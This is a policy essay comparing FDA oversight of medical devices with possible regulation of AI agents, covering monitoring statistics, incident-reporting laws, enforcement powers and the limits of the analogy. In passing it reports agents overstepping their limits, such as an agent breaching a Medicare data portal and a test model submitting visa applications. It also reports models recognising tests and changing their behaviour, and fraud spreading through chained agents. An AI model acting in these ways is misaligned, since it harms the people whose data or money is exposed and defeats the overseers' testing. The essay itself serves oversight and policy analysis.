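This argument matters more now that FDA is asking, in a 2026 discussion paper, whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitored the device more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring list three forms of monitoring from the paper: repeating the benchmark tests against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for signs that performance is getting worse. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA also asks how to divide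 the work among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others.

The case for accepting less testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterward is strongest for rare failures and those that affect unusual users, which tests before release tend to miss. More testing would delay the product without finding many of these failures. Delay also harms patients who would get no care without the product.

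A drawback of monitoring is that it finds a failure only after it has happened to someone. The record so far also gives little reason to expect monitoring to be quick. The median time to recall was 458 days, in which an agent that completes a million tasks a month would complete about 15 million. If one task in 100,000 failed seriously, there would be about 150 serious failures in that time. A regulator may also find it harder to withdraw a product that thousands of hospitals depend on than to refuse it at the start.

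FDA told makers years ago, in guidance on benefits and risks, that data collected after release could settle some questions left open at authorization. According to Lenz, it has been reluctant to leave questions open this way in practice. That reluctance makes sense, because the agency would be giving up its best chance to demand evidence in exchange for a promise to provide it later.

The trade seems acceptable only if the monitoring works at release and few people are exposed at first. Suppose an agent has completed 3,000 test tasks without an error. Its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean about ten errors in 10,000 real tasks and 1,000 in a million. The regulator can limit the agent to 10,000 tasks at first and raise the limit as the evidence improves.

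Lee and colleagues suggest another option, which is a clearance that lapses unless the maker produces confirmatory data. Under an ordinary clearance, a maker can keep selling its product even if it never does the promised study. If the clearance lapses, the maker has to stop selling, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the product is dangerous.

### A million tasks a month

Suppose 500 companies each use the invoice agent to make 2,000 payments a month, for a total of one million. If the agent fails seriously once in every 100,000 payments, for example by sending one supplier's bank details to another, there will be about ten serious failures a month. If customers report 5% of them, the regulator should expect one report every two months on average.

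When 0.5 reports are expected in a month, the chance of at least one is 1 − *e*^−0.5, or 39%. If an update doubles the failure rate, the expected number rises to one, but the chance of at least one report rises only to 1 − *e*^−1, or 63%. Whether a report arrives in a given month is therefore weak evidence of whether the failure rate has changed. Waiting for at least two reports in the same month doesn't help much, because the regulator would get a false alarm in 9% of normal months and notice the doubling in only 26% of the months after the update.

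The developer could have people review some of the agent's tasks instead. What they find depends on how the developer chooses the tasks:

| Source of information | Tasks people review each month | Serious failures found at the old rate | Serious failures found after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' reports | None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Automatic triggers | About 1,000 | 6 | 12 |

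Random sampling is nearly useless for failures this rare, because reviewers would have to check about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of finding even one. It works well for common errors, and drift often appears first as a rise in these. If the agent normally puts 1% of payments in the wrong expense category, a monthly sample of 1,000 random tasks will contain about ten such errors. The developer could investigate whenever reviewers find 16 or more. This rule would cause a false alarm in about one month in 20 and have about an 84% chance of detecting a rise to 2% in the first month.

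Automatic triggers flag signs that a task went wrong, such as a payment that someone reversed, an email sent to an unfamiliar address, or an attempt to exceed a limit. The table assumes that the triggers flag one task in 1,000, including 60% of the serious failures. If the developer investigates whenever it finds 11 or more serious failures in a month, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of normal months and will notice the doubling in the first month 65% of the time. Customers' reports would take a year to provide as much evidence, because the regulator would expect six reports a year at the old rate and 12 at the new one.

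Triggers are limited because someone has to think of them in advance. In this example they miss four serious failures a month, and reviewers would need to check about 750,000 randomly chosen unflagged tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one. The developer can measure what the triggers miss by planting faults in a copy of the system. If the triggers flag 60 out of 100 planted faults, the true share they catch is probably between 50% and 70%, at least for similar faults. Customers' reports are still useful because people notice harms that nobody wrote a trigger for.

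Logs make every other method more useful. A log of each task should record what the agent did and which version of it was running. Suppose the developer finds ten serious failures, and the logs show that seven happened among 50,000 foreign-currency payments. The failure rate for those payments is 14 in 100,000, compared with about 0.3 in 100,000 for the rest. The developer can then require approval only for foreign-currency payments. It can also search for earlier payments with the same pattern and warn customers who haven't noticed a problem.

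Device reports can't support this kind of analysis because they don't give the total number of uses and often omit the date. An agent's log could fill in most of a report form automatically. But the agent must not be able to edit the log, and customers will want limits on who can read it because it lists their payments and suppliers.

### How agent incidents come to light

So far the public has learned about many agent failures because a developer chose to publish them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. Publishing these cases helps other developers learn from them. But the cases have the same flaw as the 943 device reports, because they come without the number of tasks the agents performed. Readers can't tell from them whether OpenAI's agents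 are safer than a competitor's, and a company that publishes nothing may look better than one that publishes a lot.

An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in Australia in June 2026, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). A device maker has 30 days to submit a report after becoming aware of a reportable event. Because the 30 days start only then, the deadline does nothing to speed up a company that hasn't looked at its logs.

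Some AI developers now have legal deadlines too. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

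These deadlines are as short as those for devices or shorter, but the duties cover fewer events. California's definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a health-data portal without injuring anyone would probably fall outside this definition. FDA's malfunction rule is broader because it depends on what would be likely to happen if the failure occurred again. For agents, a regulator could apply the same test to data breaches and financial losses as well as injuries.

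The laws also apply to companies that develop the largest models. A small company that builds an invoice agent on someone else's model has no duty under California's law, although it may be the only company that can see what the agent did. The model's developer might see only harmless-looking requests to read documents and fill in forms.

Device law requires both the hospital and the maker to report a death, so FDA may still learn of it if one fails to report. A regulator of agents could likewise require reports from an agent's developer and any organization that uses it. But the Australian government was neither the agent's developer nor its user, and had no reason to look for an agent in its portal. A developer that discovers such an intrusion should therefore have to notify the owner of the affected system as well as the regulator.

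## Powers needed to enforce the rules, and who holds them for agents

A developer has little reason to report an intrusion by its agent if nobody can detect a failure to report or act on it. Device law gives FDA five main powers for such situations. Outside medicine, authorities hold only parts of these powers over agents.

### The powers behind the medical rules

FDA can keep a device off the market. A company that sells a sepsis alarm without the clearance it needs breaks the law even if the alarm works, so FDA doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt. The company has to produce the evidence for clearance, which makes sense because it has the data and wants the sale.

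FDA inspectors may enter a device maker's premises at reasonable times and read the records that device law requires, including those on complaints and design changes. Refusing them entry is itself an offense. Inspection discourages underreporting, because a maker that reports two malfunctions knows that an inspector may later find 40 complaints in its files.

FDA can demand data after a product's release by requiring reports and ordering studies. Without this power, evidence comes from whoever can collect it. Researchers in Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because they had hospital records, but most people who doubt a product don't have access to such data.

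If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, FDA can tell the maker to stop distributing it and to warn users. The maker can ask for a hearing, and FDA can then order a recall. FDA rarely has to do so because makers usually act first.

Finally, FDA can penalize false claims, since it is illegal to sell a device with a misleading label. The fines are modest. The statute capped them at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, and inflation adjustments have slightly more than doubled those limits. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges.

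Other authorities can also punish false claims about health software. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, implying that its software almost never made up something dangerous. The attorney general's investigation found the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain to customers how it calculates such figures and to warn them about harmful uses of its products.

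To support its claimed error rate, Pieces would have needed reviewers who missed nothing to check about 300,000 summaries in a row without finding a severe error. No regulator had asked for that evidence before at least four Texas hospitals started using the software. The attorney general acted under ordinary consumer law, which would work just as well against the maker of an invoice agent, but only after the agent was on sale.

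### Why control of market entry matters most

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that control of market entry does the most of the five powers to make companies produce evidence. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to research them to get an agency's approval. AI companies can sell first and deal with regulators later, and the largest can treat fines as "a budget line". The institute sees a "significant drop" in FDA's ability to act once a product is on sale.

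AI Now also notes that doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or pay for a product that FDA let through too easily, which gives the maker a second reason to have good evidence. Agents have no well-developed equivalent, although a company's insurer could refuse to cover losses from an untested payment agent.

The institute neither supports nor opposes a new agency for AI. It thinks FDA's approach works best for finished applications, because a tester can define "safe" and "effective" for a particular use. Nobody can list all the possible harms of a foundation model in advance, so the institute suggests that regulation of systemic risk in finance may be a better guide for those models. An agent that pays invoices or renews prescriptions is an application, so by this reasoning a regulator could control its entry to the market, but an agent that does whatever its owner asks is closer to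 a foundation model.

The argument relies mostly on drugs, and the record of AI devices makes it less convincing. FDA has controlled AI devices' entry to the market for three decades, yet Lunde found hardly any that researchers had tested on patient outcomes. Most makers showed only that their device was equivalent to an older one, because FDA required nothing more. Controlling entry gets a regulator little evidence beyond what it asks for. AI Now also concedes that FDA's hurdles have hindered competition, and Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who have studied approval regulation, doubt that a simple version of it would suit the most advanced AI.

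*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also finds FDA oversight weaker after a product's release. The paper uses a four-point scale to rate six arrangements that govern AI or have been proposed as models for governing it. Only FDA's gets the top rating for the power to correct or stop a product. FDA gets a lower rating, "strained", for its ability to keep working under pressure, because of weaker monitoring after release and a staff cut of about 15% while submissions were increasing. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are one analyst's judgments. The top rating for correction seems generous for AI devices, since more than half of their recalls were still unresolved when Lee and colleagues counted them.

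The UK's AI Security Institute gets the lowest rating for correction because it can't require a developer to change a model or delay a release, even if its staff find a serious problem. The staff are skilled and test the most advanced models, but developers can stop giving them access at any time.

### The American debate on an "FDA for AI"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. The next month Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the testing of new AI models to the FDA's approval of drugs. The policy that followed was much weaker than the comparison suggested.

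President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading this arrangement as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The legal publication Just Security points out that the president couldn't have created a licensing system through the order anyway, because it relies on no statute that would allow one.

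Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, on Mythos and on Fable, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government agreed to a broad release 12 days later, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

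The center, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, and that companies will treat the voluntary program as compulsory after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Others had reached the same view in June. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the order an involuntary approval system in practice.

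That seems a fair description for the few most powerful models, though there have been only two episodes. OpenAI agreed to its delay, but it didn't have much choice, since a competitor had just lost its two best products.

But the resemblance to FDA is weaker than the word "licensing" suggests. A device maker can read FDA's guidance before it applies, gets reasons if FDA refuses, and can appeal. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House finalized its framework for AI models in August but had still not published it in mid-October. So nobody outside the program can tell which models the framework covers or what it requires of them.

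The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this and proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI developers for money. It also calls for published criteria for "trusted partners", since these companies get the best models early. FDA has a similar double role, because it writes guidance and judges devices against it, but outsiders can compare that guidance with its published decisions. The NSA's tests are classified, so a hospital or bank that wants to buy a model won't see the evidence they produce, even if it is excellent.

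The program also does little about agents. It covers models with advanced hacking abilities, so an invoice agent built on an ordinary model would never go to the NSA, even if it repeatedly sent payments to the wrong account.

### Voluntary commitments and proposals for a law

In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and the government announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

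In October a government task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products. A State Department spokesman said the cause was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders warned that delays in reporting "will not be tolerated". But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about February 12, 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. For a medical device, FDA could have sent inspectors to read the maker's records that week.

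The accord got its first deadlines in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee. These steps are useful, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the company chooses the auditor. A European device maker also chooses its notified body, but only from a designated list, and it can't sell the device if the notified body refuses a certificate.

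Anthropic's chief executive wants more of these powers in law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. It also proposes that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a lab would do some of the work of FDA inspectors, but would already be there when something went wrong. The power to block training would go further than control of market entry, since it could prevent harm that a dangerous model can do inside the lab before anyone sells it.

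*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would get rules that suit them. The objection has some force, because a company trying to catch up would face costs that the leaders avoided when they were its size. But it concerns who writes the rules and whom they burden, and is no reason to think that voluntary audits would stop a dangerous model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits on the same day.

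Congress doesn't look close to passing a federal law. Duball reported in September that Trump opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Members have introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress calls early attempts. Amodei's plan, like the state reporting laws, would mostly affect the companies that build the strongest models.

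### What existing American law can do about an agent

American authorities have some powers over ordinary agents, mostly from laws that aren't about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about almost any product. In 2025 it finalized an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. As in the Pieces case, authorities demanded evidence years after the first sales.

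Banking regulators can examine a bank's payment software and, in many cases, the company that runs it for the bank. For agents outside medicine, this power is the closest equivalent to FDA's inspections, and it applies whether or not the software contains AI. It covers an agent that a bank uses to send payments, but generally not the same agent used by a furniture company's accounts department.

Criminal law applies too. The June executive order tells the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. This suits cases where a criminal sends an agent to steal records better than cases where an agent breaks in on its own initiative, because prosecutors usually have to show what a person knew or intended. In a class action over an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the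 plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defense. If the court agrees, developers will have a strong financial reason to control their agents, but a lawsuit can take years.

### How the EU's AI Act applies to agents

The AI Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system, not in a separate category. The definition includes software that works with some autonomy and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. The duties depend mainly on what the agent is for. Amendments in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the most demanding duties.

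| Duty | Who or what it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No banned practices, such as manipulation that causes significant harm | All agents | February 2, 2025 |
| Technical documentation, plus risk assessment for the most capable models | Makers of the general-purpose models that agents run on | August 2, 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Agents that interact directly with people | August 2, 2026 |
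| Risk management, logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment | Agents for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | December 2, 2027, delayed from August 2026 |
| The same | AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028, delayed from August 2027 |

The Act's duties for high-risk systems include several ideas from the medical rules. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether these people catch errors.

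The invoice agent is not on the high-risk list, so most of these duties would never apply to it. If its owner starts using it to rank job applicants, however, the agent becomes high-risk and the owner takes on the provider's duties. This partly solves the problem of agents with no fixed intended use, because responsibility moves to the person who changes the use. But an owner who types "now go through these résumés" probably won't realize that this makes them the provider of a high-risk AI system.

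High-risk agents already on sale in December 2027 will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. Such an exemption could last decades for a bridge or an X-ray machine, but it may last only a few months for an agent, because developers change agents so often. Developers could prolong it by classifying every change as insignificant.

The enforcement powers look strong on paper. National authorities can demand documents and data, and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They probably couldn't order this for an agent that only loses its owner's money. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, far more than FDA can impose. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to fine the makers of general-purpose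 models, evaluate their models and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw them. It supervises agents too, if they are made by the same company as the model they run on.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the EU's powers of correction below the FDA's because they depend on national authorities that often lack the capacity to use them. When the deadline for naming these authorities passed, 14 of the 27 member states had named none. The duties for high-risk systems have been delayed, partly because the technical standards are late. The delay gives countries more time to prepare, but it also means that an agent that screens job applicants in 2026 can operate without meeting those duties.

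### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective, which the AI Act leaves out.

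Singapore's framework is voluntary, so the government can't fine a company for ignoring it, although companies remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do. The framework is closer to FDA's guidance than to the statute behind that guidance. But companies follow FDA's guidance largely because the agency can refuse to authorize their products, and Singapore has no such power over most agents.

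### Who holds each power

The largest gap is in the power AI Now considers most important, which is the power to approve products before they are sold. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a company to get a regulator's permission before selling an ordinary agent for use outside medicine.

| Power | Medical devices in the US | Agents outside medicine in the US | Agents outside medicine in the EU |
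|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse entry to the market | FDA, for devices that need its permission | No general power; export controls and government requests have delayed a few of the strongest models | No general power; from December 2027, high-risk agents need a conformity assessment, usually by their own provider |
| Inspect | FDA | Banking regulators, for banks and many of their suppliers | National authorities, mainly for high-risk agents; the Commission, for general-purpose models |
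| Demand data | FDA, including new studies | The FTC and state attorneys general, when they investigate; some states, for serious incidents involving the largest models | National authorities and the Commission |
| Order a recall | FDA, for probable serious harm or death | No general power; a court can order a company to stop | National authorities, for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights; the Commission, for general-purpose models |
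| Penalize false claims | FDA, the FTC and state attorneys general | The FTC and state attorneys general | National consumer authorities; AI Act fines for misleading a regulator |

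## Where the comparison with medical devices fails

FDA can keep a device off the market, but no authority has a comparable general power over agents. Whether regulators should follow medicine's example and create one depends on how closely agents resemble the products FDA controls.

The FDA uses what Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call approval regulation. A company has to test a new product before selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the sale. They argue that a simple version of this would be a poor fit for the most advanced AI models because the product is hard to define, its harms are deeply uncertain, its risks may spread from one person or system to others, and many different organizations build and use it.

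Carpenter's earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out what approval regulation needs in order to work. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company responsible for it, confirm that the company has run its tests, and see the results. Experts must be able to list most of the things that could go wrong and estimate how often they will. It also helps if there are few enough companies to watch. Drugs mostly meet these conditions. Doctors know, for example, that a drug can damage the liver, and they can detect the damage and count the cases, though medicine took a century or more to reach that point.

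Carpenter and Ezell were writing about frontier models and catastrophes, and an agent that pays small invoices raises easier questions. The standard they use for comparison is also stricter than any that most medical software has faced. Carpenter's main examples are drugs and devices that need premarket approval, and very few AI devices have gone through that process.

### An agent without a single intended use

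A general agent might book a flight in the morning and compare two cancer treatments in the afternoon. Carpenter points out that if a regulator defines the product too broadly, inspectors have too many products to examine closely and miss dangerous ones, while too narrow a definition leaves dangerous ones unreviewed. Companies can also adapt an existing model cheaply, and models may one day produce new models, so the regulator has to decide which versions count as new products.

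Evidence from different deployments is also harder to combine. Drug regulators can pool results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Two companies that give the same agent different instructions and tools are not really using the same product, so a clean record at one is weak evidence about the other. This also weakens the case for anything like 510(k) clearance.

FDA regulates the finished product rather than the model inside it. The language model in UpDoc's app could presumably discuss almost anything, but FDA cleared the app only for insulin instructions. This approach works well for any agent that a company sells for one job.

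Regulating by intended use works less well for an agent that will attempt whatever its owner types. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the EU's AI Act, finds it unsettled whether authorities must accept a provider's stated intended use or can look at how people actually use the agent. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service.

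That default is good because a provider gains nothing by staying vague. But a regulator should accept an exclusion only if the product enforces it, for example by having no access to job applicants' files.

Medical regulators haven't solved this either. Eglovitch reports that FDA lists uncertainty about the bounds of intended use among the risks of generative AI devices. Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions are devices.

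### Combinations that no single company tests

Suppose a company uses three agents from different developers. One summarizes emails from suppliers, another uses the summaries to update the supplier list, and the third is the invoice agent, which pays only suppliers on that list. A fraudster emails the company, posing as a supplier with a new bank account. The first agent summarizes the email accurately, the second updates the account number, and the invoice agent pays a known supplier the correct amount. The money goes to the fraudster even though each agent did what its developer tested it to do.

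Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this kind of failure a cross-layer cascade because it starts in one part of a system and spreads through the connections to others. Mirto and colleagues warn that testing the parts separately can miss such failures. There are also too many combinations to test them all, since an owner who can choose from 20 tools can put together more than a million different sets.

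The same difficulty arises in hospitals. *Beyond Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a network in which agents at different institutions learn from one another's work. It is unclear whether each hospital's agent would need its own FDA clearance or the FDA could evaluate the network as one system, and what standard would apply to patterns of reasoning that emerge from the network but that nobody designed. If the agents are in several EU countries, it is also unclear which country's rules apply. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* calls for research on systems made up of other systems and describes the approval routes for agentic devices as unclear.

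Drug law's concept of a sponsor is useful here. Carpenter explains that the sponsor is the company that submits the application and answers to FDA for the drug, even if another company discovered the molecule. For a combination of agents, the sponsor could be the organization that connects them. It would have to test the combination or buy one that a vendor had already tested.

The sponsor would also need to track what it had connected. Fan and colleagues suggest that a medical agent's label could list its tools, permissions, known failures and monitoring plan. They argue that governance has to cover the model's outputs and also which actions need approval, how the organization logs those actions and who is accountable for harm. A regulator could then treat a change to the listed tools or permissions as a change to the product.

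A small company won't be able to test much, but it can still use safeguards that work whichever agent makes the mistake. For example, the fraud fails if the company's bank holds the first payment to any changed account until someone has phoned the supplier on the old number.

### Harm to people who never chose the agent

A patient who takes a risky drug usually stands to gain from it, and device law also weighs the benefits to patients against the risks to them. An agent's owner can benefit while someone else is harmed. People whose records were behind the Australian Medicare portal gained nothing from the OpenAI agent that broke into it, and nobody had asked them to accept the risk.

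Medicine has some experience of harm to outsiders. An agent that prescribed antibiotics too freely would encourage resistant bacteria, which can infect people who never used the agent. Carpenter mentions biological products whose risks can spread from person to person, and adds that infectious disease specialists often know at least some of the warning signs. So a regulator of agents can still weigh benefits against risks, as long as it counts everyone affected, but it may not be able to estimate the risks.

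Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance to show what a regulator would have to know. The total harm in a period is the sum of the costs of all the harmful events:

*X* = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of events and each *Y* is the cost of one of them. If the costs don't depend on how many events there are, the expected total is the expected number of events multiplied by their average cost.

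In the earlier example, the invoice agent made a million payments a month and had ten serious failures a month. If each failure costs $200, the expected loss is $2,000 a month. If one failure in 1,000 instead spreads to many customers and costs $5 million, the average cost per failure rises to about $5,200 and the expected loss to $52,000 a month. But such a failure would happen only about once in eight years, so there is an 89% chance that a full year of monitoring won't include one. In that case, the regulator would see losses of $2,000 a month and conclude that the agent was fairly safe.

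This example at least assumes that someone knows about the $5 million. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter thinks advanced AI may be worse, because people can't list all the possible events. He also warns about what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

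His remedy is "speculative pathology", in which people, perhaps with help from AI models, would write detailed accounts of harms that haven't happened yet and try to estimate their costs, as military planners do in war games. He adds that one horrifying story shouldn't automatically lead to the strictest rule, and that the exercise should include how people would respond. The second point is essential because almost any technology looks unacceptable in a story where nobody reacts.

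The invoice agent has only a few likely harms. It can pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, pay twice, or leak bank details. Measured failure rates are a reasonable basis for approving an agent like that. As agents gain access to more systems, regulators should rely less on past failure rates and more on limits to how far a failure can spread, such as a way to stop every copy of an agent at once. Common international rules would also matter more than they do for drugs, because developers may prefer countries with weaker rules and the harm can cross borders.

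### Tasks without outcomes or a standard of care

Researchers can find out whether a patient with sepsis survived, and doctors can say what a competent colleague would have done. An agent that plans a marketing campaign is harder to judge, because a fall in sales may be due to a bad plan or to something unrelated, such as a wet summer.

The contrast is smaller in practice. Medicine has good measures of patient outcomes, but researchers have rarely tested medical AI against them, and regulators have seldom used them to judge medical software. FDA suggests comparing open-ended outputs with clinicians' judgment, but concedes that such studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints" (quoted by Innolitics), which means they may be too small to show whether patients benefit. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* adds that current benchmarks mostly score isolated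 predictions on fixed data, so they miss tasks in which one decision affects the next.

A regulator of agents may not have to measure quality at first. Carpenter recalls that under a 1906 law the US government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but generally couldn't require approval first. Congress began requiring safety approval for new drugs in 1938, but didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. A regulator of agents could similarly begin by testing whether the marketing agent leaks customers' data or spends more than its budget, and let the customer decide whether the campaign was any good. This would work less well for tax or legal advice, because many customers can't tell good advice from bad. For those tasks, a panel of accountants or lawyers could do the job of FDA's panel of clinicians.

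Drug regulators also use surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about. The FDA often approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumors, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. For agents, the surrogate could be the number of payments staff reverse or tasks they redo. Critics doubt that every drug approved this way delivers the promised benefit, and the same doubt would apply to agents, since a developer could reduce the number of reversed payments by making payments harder to reverse.

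### Reviewers without a license

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that health law traditionally assumes licensed professionals and institutions make decisions and are responsible for errors. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* places accountability with the professional who approves a diagnosis or treatment, even when agents do much of the work. Approval regulation depends on this arrangement more than people notice. Carpenter points out that licenses control who can prescribe an approved drug, courts can hold people liable for harm, and insurers generally pay only for care from recognized providers. Most people who supervise an agent work under none of these controls.

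The main advantage of a license is that a regulator knows who is responsible and can take the license away. It doesn't guarantee that the holder will catch errors, as the experiment with wrong mammogram ratings showed. An organization that uses agents could partly reproduce this arrangement by naming a person responsible for each agent, testing that person with planted errors and giving them the power to stop the agent. Some supervisors, such as accountants and engineers, already hold licenses that they could lose. But if supervisors don't have a fair chance of catching an error, making them liable only shifts the blame from the company to them.

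When someone uses an agent to manage household bills, there is no professional between that person and the agent. The developer is then the sensible party to hold liable, as IDx was for the errors of its eye-screening software.

Medicine is also starting to let software act without a licensed reviewer. Under Utah's plans, an AI will eventually issue some prescriptions without a physician's prior approval. The rule that exempts some software because professionals use it will make less sense as those professionals stop making the decisions.

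### Attackers, and models that recognize a test

A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but an agent may be less consistent, partly because it reads emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, concludes that systems which plan, act and learn in a loop give attackers more places to attack.

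Random testing is a poor way to measure how vulnerable an agent is to attack. An agent that fails on one input in 100,000 has a 97% chance of passing all of 3,000 random tests. An attacker who finds the right input can use it every day until somebody notices.

The model may also detect that it is being tested and change its behavior, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports recent models do. The paper argues that full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, doesn't solve the problem. FDA has little experience with this because most of the AI devices it has authorized are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess.

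FDA's proposed benchmarks do include deliberate attempts to manipulate the software, according to Innolitics. Carpenter considers another model, the stress tests that regulators use to see how a bank would cope in a crisis. These are closer to a deliberate search for weaknesses than a drug trial is. But he knows of no financial regulator that requires a stress test before a company can release a product, so a regulator would still have to decide what result should keep an agent off the market.

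The regulator should keep tests before release, since an agent that fails them is plainly not ready. But a pass justifies less confidence than the earlier formula for error-free runs suggests. The regulator should give more weight to checks on real tasks, which the agent is less likely to recognize, and to limits outside the agent. For example, a payment system with a $200 limit will reject anything larger whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test.

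### Reviews that take longer than a model lasts

FDA received UpDoc's application on September 29, 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later, on December 23, which is quick for an AI device. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had released Fable by June 12, at most 72 days later. If a developer had applied to use Mythos on the day it was announced, and the review had taken as long as UpDoc's, the developer would still have been waiting when Fable came out.

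Even when review is slow, the delay doesn't have to grow with each new model. If a supplier releases a model every 60 days and the developer applies immediately each time, the developer's customers will always have a model that is between 85 and 145 days old. Many businesses run older software than that. The number of applications is a bigger problem. If 500 agents followed that schedule, a regulator would receive about 3,000 applications a year, roughly ten times the number of AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2025.

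Change-control plans would reduce the number, but only if they covered new language models, which UpDoc's plan doesn't appear to do.

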